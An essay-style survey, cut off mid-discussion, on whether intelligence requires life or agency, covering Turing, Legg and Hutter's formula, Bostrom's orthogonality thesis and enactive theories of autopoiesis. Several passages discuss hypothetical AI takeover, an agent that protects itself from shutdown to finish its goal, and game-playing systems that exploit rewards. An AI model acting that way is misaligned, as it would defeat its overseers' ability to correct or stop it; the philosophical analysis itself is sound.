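# Whether Intelligence Can Be Separated from Life and Agency

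## What is meant by intelligence, life and agency

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all ask whether intelligence depends on life, or on having goals of one's own. For most of history the question had little practical importance, because the only intelligent things anyone could study were animals, including humans, and animals are alive and act to stay alive. Computers changed this, because some of them now do work that would count as intelligent in a person, without eating, growing or healing.

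A program that proves theorems is a good first case. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which joins a language model to AlphaZero, the learning method that had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof trains itself to prove statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system it belonged to scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 Olympiad problems, one short of a gold medal. A much bigger result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians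 must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it. How to divide the credit is less clear, since Alpöge worked with the model, but Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

AlphaProof and Claude have no metabolism. They do not make or repair the hardware they run on, and people supply their electricity. A finished proof does not help the program that produced it continue to exist.

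Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that this does not count against calling such programs intelligent. People infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and by that standard, they argue, current language models have it too. Jaeger (2023) disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and a machine has no such drive. In his view, agency requires that drive, and true general intelligence requires agency. Jaeger wrote before the recent proofs, but he allowed that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself refute him.

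The philosopher Tim Maudlin took a position between these two in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table could answer every typed question correctly, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so how an output was produced is relevant evidence. Maudlin would infer intelligence from good behaviour more readily in a living being, even a silicon-based alien, than in a machine that engineers had built to produce such behaviour. He treats life as evidence of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than Jaeger's that intelligence requires life.

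### Intelligence and life

Computer scientists have mostly defined intelligence in terms of goals. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) collects several such definitions. James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to select actions that raise the probability of achieving goals in an uncertain environment, and Ben Goertzel defined it as the achievement of complex goals in complex environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter considered both the range of tasks and the performance on each. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but lacks this range, and Chen and colleagues use it as their example of a thing without general intelligence.

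Jaeger sets a stricter minimum for general intelligence, with seven parts: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks only the first three can take the form of an algorithm, and learning only in part. Accepting this list settles much of the dispute before any machine is examined, because a system that cannot set its own goals then lacks general intelligence by definition. A more neutral definition is that intelligence is the capacity to solve problems or reach goals across many situations, which leaves open whether anything else is necessary.

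Life has no agreed definition either. Biologists usually give a list of traits: metabolism, steady internal conditions, growth, response to stimuli, reproduction, and adaptation over generations. Every list has awkward cases, such as mules, which cannot reproduce, and fire, which consumes fuel, grows and spreads. The trait that matters most for intelligence is self-maintenance. In Jaeger's account, a cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts, including membranes. They can do this only in the right internal fluid, which the membranes maintain by controlling what passes in and out. Each process depends on the others, and the cell as a whole manufactures itself, which theorists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Like a cell, a flame needs a constant flow of energy, but it does not build the structures that keep it burning.

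Animacy and sentience are easy to confuse with life. Animacy is the quality of seeming alive to people, and a robot that jerks back from the edge of a stair may have a lot of it. Sentience is the capacity to feel, for instance, pleasure or pain. Moss is alive, but it has little animacy for most people and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing.

### Agency and autonomy

Functional agency is behaviour reliably directed at a goal, wherever the goal came from. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) divide it into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and one's own state, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, choosing among those actions, planning and tracking progress, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so Chai and Railton describe a profile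 rather than draw a single line between agents and other things.

Chai and Railton's examples include a motion-sensitive light switch, which responds to a stimulus in one fixed way and has next to no agency. The larva of a sponge has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on as dust builds up is similarly limited. Chai and Railton count both the larva and the vacuum cleaner as agents of a limited kind, unlike a grain of sand that a current happens to carry along the same path. Other accounts set different criteria for agency. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises the account of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which required interaction with the environment, operation without direct external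 control, and learning, but did not mention goals.

Autonomous agency is narrower. It means acting for goals that arise from the system's own need to keep itself going. Jaeger's example is a bacterium that swims toward higher concentrations of food. Nobody gave it this task, and on his account it relies on simple evolved mechanisms, without thought or intention. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) compares a thermostat with a cell. A thermostat corrects departures from a target temperature, but a designer chose what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success. A cell produces the machinery it uses to sense and act, and its own survival determines what counts as failure. López-Díaz and Gershenson would reserve the word "agency" for something stronger still, the ability of a self-maintaining system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings based on what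 may happen next. They concede that researchers do not agree on where agency begins.

"Autonomy" is similarly ambiguous. Engineers use it to mean the ability to work "with minimal or no human intervention after deployment", a definition quoted in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026). In the enactive approach, a research programme that explains mind as the activity by which living beings maintain themselves in their surroundings, autonomy is an organisation that produces and maintains itself. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous in the engineering sense but not at all in the enactive sense. A yeast cell in a brewer's vat is fully autonomous in the enactive sense, even though people control its temperature, its food and when it dies.

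*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree and as separate from flexibility: generative AI can be very flexible within tasks that others have set, while organisms regulate themselves to serve their own needs. But the two senses overlap in one respect, because engineers already want AI agents to maintain coherent goals over long stretches of work, and maintaining goals is part of biological autonomy.

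### Three questions

With these terms in place, the dispute over the theorem-prover comes apart into three questions.

- Can there be intelligence without life?
- Can there be intelligence without agency?
- Can there be agency without life?

Jaeger answers no to all of them, at least for anything that runs as an algorithm on a digital computer. He predicts that if artificial general intelligence ever arrives, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence is possible without life. They also write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare a language model with the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. They grant that present models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, thought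 they rejected the need for autonomy too quickly. He wrote that it is at least plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and that the example of an oracle does not show otherwise.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence requires motivation but not a living body. Motivation is necessary because a system that pursues a goal must be able to rank what it perceives as better or worse for that goal. A living body is not, because staying alive is, on this view, just one task that happens to be hard enough to require intelligence. Other hard tasks might require it too, even if all the intelligent agents known so far have been organisms.

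Chai and Railton are close to this position. They hold that intelligence and agency evolved together, and that acting is a main way of learning, since every action tests an expectation. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, whose developers found that it played better as they removed human input and let it learn by playing against itself. This supports the claim that agency is a powerful route to intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence requires agency. Chai and Railton themselves mention AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures and that people do not usually consider an agent.

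The answers partly depend on one another. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires agency and that a lifeless machine can be intelligent has to accept that there can be lifeless agents. Chai and Railton tie intelligence to agency, as does Jaeger, but they mean different kinds of agency, so their claims conflict for almost every machine. Chai and Railton mean the functional kind, which their robot vacuum cleaner already has to a small degree. Jaeger means the kind that only self-maintaining systems have.

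### Six cases

A language model is a large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question piece by piece and then stops. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a task and access to tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and feeds the result of each step back to it so that it can choose the next. People still set most of the tasks, as Chai and Railton note, and the system is free to choose only its sub-goals and plans.

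| Case | Alive | Functional agency | Autonomous agency | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Minimal (disputed) | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Disputed |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Disputed |
| Chess program | No | Yes, within the game (disputed) | No | Disputed |
| Language model answering a question | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| The same model as an agent with tools | No | Yes (disputed) | No | Disputed |

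The dispute about the thermostat is mostly over whether so little goal-directedness counts as agency. The bacterium and the plant are autonomous agents by Jaeger's standard, but López-Díaz and Gershenson would want evidence that the organism anticipates and does not merely restore itself after a disturbance. Both organisms solve problems, but whether they are intelligent depends on how wide a range of situations they must be able to solve problems in. A chess program more clearly lacks the necessary range, however well it plays.

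The last two rows describe the same network with different arrangements around it. If the second arrangement has functional agency, that agency belongs to the whole set-up and cannot be identified by examining the network alone. Some researchers doubt that the second arrangement has it. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) claims that these systems struggle to satisfy any of the usual criteria of agency, but acknowledges that this view is contrarian because the systems seem, on their face, to amply satisfy them.

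The columns for life and autonomous agency agree in every row. But the definition of autonomous agency doesn't require cells or chemistry, so a machine that had to work to keep itself going might one day qualify as an autonomous agent without being alive.

### Consciousness and risk

The table has no column for consciousness, which is a separate question. A system can solve a problem or pursue a goal whether or not it feels anything, and López-Díaz and Gershenson credit cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, with helping to separate goal-directed organisation from conscious intention. Some theorists do connect the two. Jaeger thinks that algorithms cannot become conscious because they lack the agency and cognition that consciousness requires. But whether a system feels anything matters mainly for people's obligations to it, while its potential effects on people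 depend primarily on its abilities and goals.

The same facts have produced both alarm and reassurance on that second matter. Jaeger calls artificial superintelligence an unrealistic myth and wants public debate to address the dangers of today's narrow tools, because he thinks true agency in machines is extremely unlikely. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Such scenarios rest on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, compared it to a private company reporting that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*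 contrasts this with a much calmer view, that the ability to settle famous conjectures may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

Agency brings its own risks, even when people set the goals. A driverless car has to make split-second decisions without consulting anyone, and Chai and Railton point out that its human controllers lose oversight as it gains autonomy in this way. Chen and colleagues hold that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence. Erika Johnson reports, in their university's account of the work, that they still regard growing autonomy in AI systems as a reason to treat responsible design and shared governance as urgent. Jaeger's reassurance therefore depends on a further premise, that only a system with goals of its own could do large-scale harm. Bostrom's imaginary machine challenges that premise, because its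 only final goal was the one its users gave it.

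## The view that intelligence is separate from life and from motives

Bostrom's imaginary machine is dangerous because its intelligence would work equally well for any goal. Many computer scientists and philosophers think of intelligence this way, as a general ability that anything could have and use for any purpose. They hold that whether something is intelligent depends on what it can do, not on whether it is alive, and that being intelligent does not determine what it will try to do. Alan Turing made the best-known early argument for the claim about life, and the claim about motives goes back to David Hume.

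### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game, to avoid a dispute about the meaning of "machine" and "think". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

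Turing used typed messages to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator cannot tell whether a player breathes or eats, so being alive can affect the result only if it affects the answers.

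Turing also had a reason to think that the material does not matter. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unfinished nineteenth-century design, was to be entirely mechanical, yet with enough storage and time it could have done any calculation that an electronic computer can. Turing concluded that brains and computers both using electricity was "only a very superficial similarity", and that people should look for similarities of function instead. He conceded that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, does not move in sudden jumps between definite states, and that a computer could not predict exactly what such a system would do. But he thought that a computer could still give the right sort of answers, which are all the interrogator sees.

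Turing touched on life once, in reply to the objection that God gave souls to humans but not to animals or machines. He said he would find this more convincing if it grouped animals with humans, because a typical living thing differs more from a lifeless one than humans do from other animals. He did not think that this difference stopped machines from thinking, but he recognised that life would be a less arbitrary dividing line than humanity.

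The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners find out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions about it. Turing thought Jefferson would have to give similar credit to a machine that could defend its choice of words in a sonnet as well as a good student could. Chen and colleagues' argument about language models is a modern version of this reply.

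The imitation game can provide evidence that a machine thinks, but not that it doesn't. Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, just as a person pretending to be a computer would fail because of slow arithmetic. He even expected a successful machine to make deliberate mistakes in its sums. Because the game rewards such mistakes, it is a poor way to compare a dog, a chess program and a machine that thinks in its own way.

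### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure that would cover all of these. They condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of those definitions, by Kevin Warwick, was about sustaining a successful life, but they did not adopt survival as the standard. They remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

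They then expressed the sentence mathematically. The environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but a better learner would keep count and change its guess if they turned out to be biased.

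The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most.

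This weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test should answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and makes the next one 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents that favor simple patterns, at least on average.

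A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game with K = 2 and a maze with K = 4, and that an agent called Ada expects a reward of 0.9 in the coin game and 0.4 in the maze. Her score is

$$2^{-2} \times 0.9 + 2^{-4} \times 0.4 = 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25$$

Another agent, Bob, has the opposite strengths, earning 0.4 in the coin game and 0.9 in the maze. His rewards add up to the same total, but he scores only about 0.16 because the coin game has four times the weight of the maze.

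The real sum has infinitely many terms, so a high score requires an agent to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it only plays chess. A simple program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would do better. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a mathematical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward, which no computer or organism could do.

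Nothing in the formula refers to life. The agent is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far, and the rule could describe a program or a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would not depend on hardware, "such as silicon or biological neurons". Like Turing, they argue that consciousness and understanding matter to what an agent can do only if they measurably improve its performance, in which case the score already reflects them.

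The same argument extends to life, and I think it is the best argument for the performance view.

When intelligence is measured by how well something copes with new situations, organisms will score higher if their metabolism helps them cope, and a lifeless machine that copes equally well will get the same score. Someone who denies that lifeless things can be intelligent then has to either name a task they will fail, which others can test, or claim that two things can succeed equally at everything and still differ in intelligence.

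Some philosophers do make the latter claim. Maudlin's giant look-up table comes from an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, and Legg and Hutter discuss it directly. They say they would not care if an agent with a very high score turned out to be an absurdly large table of stored answers, because it could still solve a huge range of problems. Their position is consistent, but it shows that they measure what an agent can do, not what explains its success. The performance view also leaves open how well lifeless things will perform, so Jaeger could accept the formula and still predict that no algorithm will ever get a high score.

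The formula has technical problems too. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. K also depends on which computer runs the programs. On a computer that gave the maze K = 2 and the coin game K = 4, the maze would be the simpler environment, and Ada and Bob would swap scores. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change this way, although they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that their informal definition resembles many others based on performance, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the mathematics. These objections all concern the weights, and changing the weights would not make the formula depend on whether an agent is alive.

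Agency is harder to leave out, because the formula needs actions and rewards. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but they say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. The agent does not have to want the reward. Turing similarly proposed to train a "child machine" with reward and punishment signals, and noted that these did not presuppose any feelings. Even a program that acts at random gets a score, though a low one. But a high score requires behaviour that reliably earns rewards across many environments, which is already functional agency.

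A measure of performance need not include action. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, test-takers only have to predict how sequences of graded complexity continue, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter prefer their own measure because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". That is a good reason to include action in a measure of practical usefulness, but it does not show that an excellent spectator would lack intelligence.

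In their model, rewards come from the environment, so the agent does not choose its own goal. They concede that this is artificial, since in humans the equivalent of a reward is partly internal, such as the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with full control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world. An engineer could then replace the goal system without changing the rest of the agent.

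### Intelligence and final goals

Hume separated goals from reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A woman can work out that there is water in a jug, but she reaches for it only if she wants to drink. Hume even said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

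Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar claim about artificial minds with the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, an agent could "in principle" have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The thesis is named after orthogonal axes, which are at right angles, because an agent's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other. A superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

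Bostrom's thesis uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational agent needs more than this skill. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, since the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he were very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence" for this ability.

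The thesis also covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Any intelligent agent will change its intermediate aims as it learns. Bostrom allows some exceptions even for final goals. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's "in principle" means that nearly all combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, not that they are equally likely or equally easy to build. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* calls the thesis obviously true in principle and obviously false in practice, because some combinations are much easier to build than others. Bostrom would probably agree with most of this, since he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one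 with human values.

The thesis does not depend on Hume being right either. Even if some beliefs can motivate people without a desire, a strong enough desire for something else might override them. A highly intelligent machine might also never form those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom's thesis, however, is about agents, which already have goals. It implies that intelligence does not determine which goals an agent has, but the further claim that something could be intelligent without having any goals needs its own argument.

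### Whether intelligence would bring morality

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth pursuing, much as it would discover truths of mathematics, and would then give up on counting sand. The philosopher Leonard Dung discusses a version of this objection by Olle Häggström. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out its premises:

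1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. People can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them too.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Each premise has serious support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent favoured internalism, while 45 per cent opposed it. Fewer will accept the whole argument, and Dung points out that realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

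Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how clever agents will behave. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give excellent moral advice, but never feel the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she doesn't fully mean words like "ought". They could say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, so Dung finds no comfort in this view.

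A moral realist might answer that such a machine must be missing some knowledge, and so is less intelligent than it could be. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, arguing that a machine could lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral truth and still be superb at prediction and planning. If intelligence by definition includes moral insight, then the paperclip machine is not a superintelligence, but its abilities are the same. Dung's reply therefore seems right about the danger.

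Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object instead that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could, but doubts that it would have any reason to change its goal, because a machine that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it starts wanting something else. Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he came to want his team to lose, he might join the other side, so by his present standards the change would be bad.

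People do change their deepest goals, however. Dung suggests that humans' truly final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This would make love and religious faith mere means to biological ends, which many people would not accept. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, is more plausible but needs evidence.

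Peter Railton has offered some evidence against this view. Psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits, which suggests to him that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features may depend on each other. If so, highly intelligent systems might acquire some moral sensitivity by default. Dung answers that moral understanding is not the same as moral motivation. This reply is weaker against Railton than against Häggström, because being responsive to moral considerations could include being moved by them, and Railton claims only that this is likely, not necessary.

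In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and engineers decide what earns a reward. Dung notes that the same methods can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended, which shows that great skill can serve a pointless goal, at least within a game. Dung leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could produce all the abilities a superintelligence would need, and whether systems trained in other ways have final goals at all.

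### The argument from evolution

Bostrom treats the separation of intelligence from goals as a warning. The psychologist Steven Pinker interpreted it more optimistically in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and called the goals extraneous to it, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, stories about robots that enslave humanity project the psychology of aggressive male primates onto machines. John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist who wrote for the same collection, likewise distinguished the motives that evolution built into humans from the ability to solve problems.

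The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave the fullest version in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence provides the means to achieve goals, but not the goals.
2. Animals have a drive to survive, and some have a drive to dominate, because natural selection favoured these drives.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
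4. So AI systems have no evolved drive to survive or dominate.
5. So AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, unless people give them one.
6. So AI systems are unlikely to take over by accident.

Bostrom could accept the first four steps. He too warns against attributing human passions to machines, and says that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or reputation for their own sake.

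Zador and LeCun support the distinction between intelligence and dominance with examples from other species. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. In both species the males fight over access to females, so the desire to dominate seems to depend more on testosterone than on intelligence. These examples are good evidence that intelligence alone does not create a desire for dominance. They are weaker evidence about the survival instinct, because elephants and orangutans avoid death as much as any other animal. No evolved species could show what an intelligent agent without that instinct would be like.

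The argument is weakest where it moves from "no evolved drive" (step 4) to "no drive" (step 5). Evolution is one way to acquire a drive to survive, and the argument needs to rule out the others. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes one other way by quoting the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis includes the same idea. Such an agent would protect itself without any instinct or fear of death, because it could not finish its task if it were switched off.

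Step 3 is also open to question. *The Selfish Machine* reports the optimists' argument, then examines how far natural selection might apply to AI development after all. Developers who keep and copy some systems and discard others are selecting among them, but selection need not favour selfishness, as breeding dogs for tameness shows.

The reassuring argument remains popular. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) contrasts real systems with the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it. *Apocalypse AI* (Shermer, 2017) quotes a different reassurance, that an AI that wants anything will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from humans. This argument allows that an AI might have wants. It also relies on people being able to enforce the punishments, since a machine that could avoid them would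 have little reason to behave.

Pinker and Bostrom therefore start from the same premise, that intelligence is an ability to reach goals and that the goals come from somewhere else. Pinker infers that intelligence will not make a machine malevolent. Bostrom's inference, that it will not make a machine benevolent either, is compatible with Pinker's, and both are sound. But Pinker's reassurance also depends on assuming that people will give machines sensible goals and that the machines will pursue them sensibly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that a machine clever enough to take over the world would not be foolish enough to misunderstand its instructions so badly. Bostrom worries about a machine that understands what people meant but has a different goal.

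## The view that intelligence requires a living agent

Legg and Hutter thought that an engineer could replace a machine's goals without changing the rest of the machine. But a bacterium consists entirely of processes that keep it alive. Its goal of staying alive is therefore not a separate part, and it is hard to see how anyone could replace that goal without changing the rest of the cell. From this, some biologists and philosophers conclude that only things organised this way have goals of their own, and several add that intelligence requires such goals.

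### A network that makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis in the 1970s to explain what makes an individual organism alive. The philosopher Evan Thompson quotes their definition in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022). It describes a network of processes that produce components, which must both keep regenerating the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. Thompson calls these conditions self-production and self-distinction. A cell meets both, since its reactions build the membrane and the membrane keeps the reactants together. A car factory meets neither, because it makes cars rather than its own parts, and a building firm put up its walls.

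The definition concerns how a system is organised, whatever its materials. Thompson gives the example of a cow, Bessie, who has replaced much of her matter since she was a calf but has been a self-producing system throughout. The definition does not require reproduction, because an individual has to exist before it can reproduce, so a sterile mule counts as alive.

*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that the parts of a tree produce and preserve one another. The parts of a watch also exist for one another's sake, but they do not produce one another.

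### A being with something to lose

A cell's proteins break down, and they would not last long outside the cell even if the temperature and chemistry around them stayed the same. Enactive theorists call this condition precariousness, meaning that the processes that make up a system run down unless the rest of the system keeps renewing them.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that an organism has a stake in what happens to it because its existence is precarious. He compared organisms with a target-seeking torpedo, which senses its target and corrects its course much as a shark does when it chases a seal. But the torpedo exists just as fully when it is switched off, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps going, and so, Jonas wrote, "threatened with extinction, it is concerned in existing". Froese and Ziemke say the same of robots, since a robot with a flat battery is still the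 same robot.

Jonas called an organism's relation to matter "needful freedom". The organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms, because it can replace them, but it needs a constant supply of new ones. When this exchange stops for good, the organism is dead. Dormant bacterial spores are an awkward case because they can survive for years with almost no metabolism and then revive. Jonas's defenders could say that a spore came from such an exchange and has to restart it before it can do anything, but they would have to admit that living things can pause the exchange.

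The most doubtful step is from precariousness to concern. A cell will cease to exist if its metabolism stops, but it doesn't obviously follow that anything matters to the cell. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that the step is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also appeal to experience, following the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. People know at first hand that things matter to them, and it is reasonable to think that things matter to other animals too. This is good evidence that some organisms care about things, but it does not show which feature is responsible, since people and dogs have brains as well as metabolisms.

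Organisms do not always act to stay alive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Jaeger replies that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do it for offspring, relatives or others of their species, and that human suicide, the main exception, takes considerable effort to overcome an innate instinct. This explains how self-sacrifice could evolve, but it also means that an organism's behaviour can serve something other than its own survival. A better reply is that self-maintenance is what enables a thing to have goals at all, but not every goal has to be about self-maintenance. The bee had to keep herself alive for weeks before she could sting. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, similarly hold that an organism's norms can concern its established patterns of behaviour as well as its immediate survival.

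### How a cell can do better or worse

Thompson and other enactive theorists think Maturana and Varela's original definition of life as self-production is incomplete. Under that definition, a cell can only be intact or gone. Thompson also describes synthetic chemical systems that meet its two conditions with little more than a membrane that helps produce more membrane. These systems have no metabolism and do nothing in response to their surroundings.

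Di Paolo (2005) supplied the missing condition, which he called adaptivity, in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. Every living system has a limit of viability, beyond which it falls apart. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is taking it towards this limit or away from it, and it acts to turn changes towards the limit into changes away from it.

A simple example shows why this is more than self-production. Suppose a cell burns 5 units of energy a minute, has 30 units stored, and falls apart if the store reaches zero. It can absorb 4 units a minute on the left side of a dish and 6 on the right. The cell would be intact on either side now, but on the left its store will run out in 30 minutes, while on the right the store will grow. An adaptive cell detects the decline and moves before the store runs out. The left side is worse for this cell than the right, whether or not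 an outside observer judges it so.

In later work, which Kiverstein and colleagues draw on, Di Paolo connected these norms with a tension between self-production and self-distinction. A cell has to take in matter and energy to produce itself, but it also has to keep out whatever would break it up if it is to remain distinct from its surroundings. It would not survive if it were completely open or completely sealed, so it has to keep regulating what it lets in, and it can do this well or badly.

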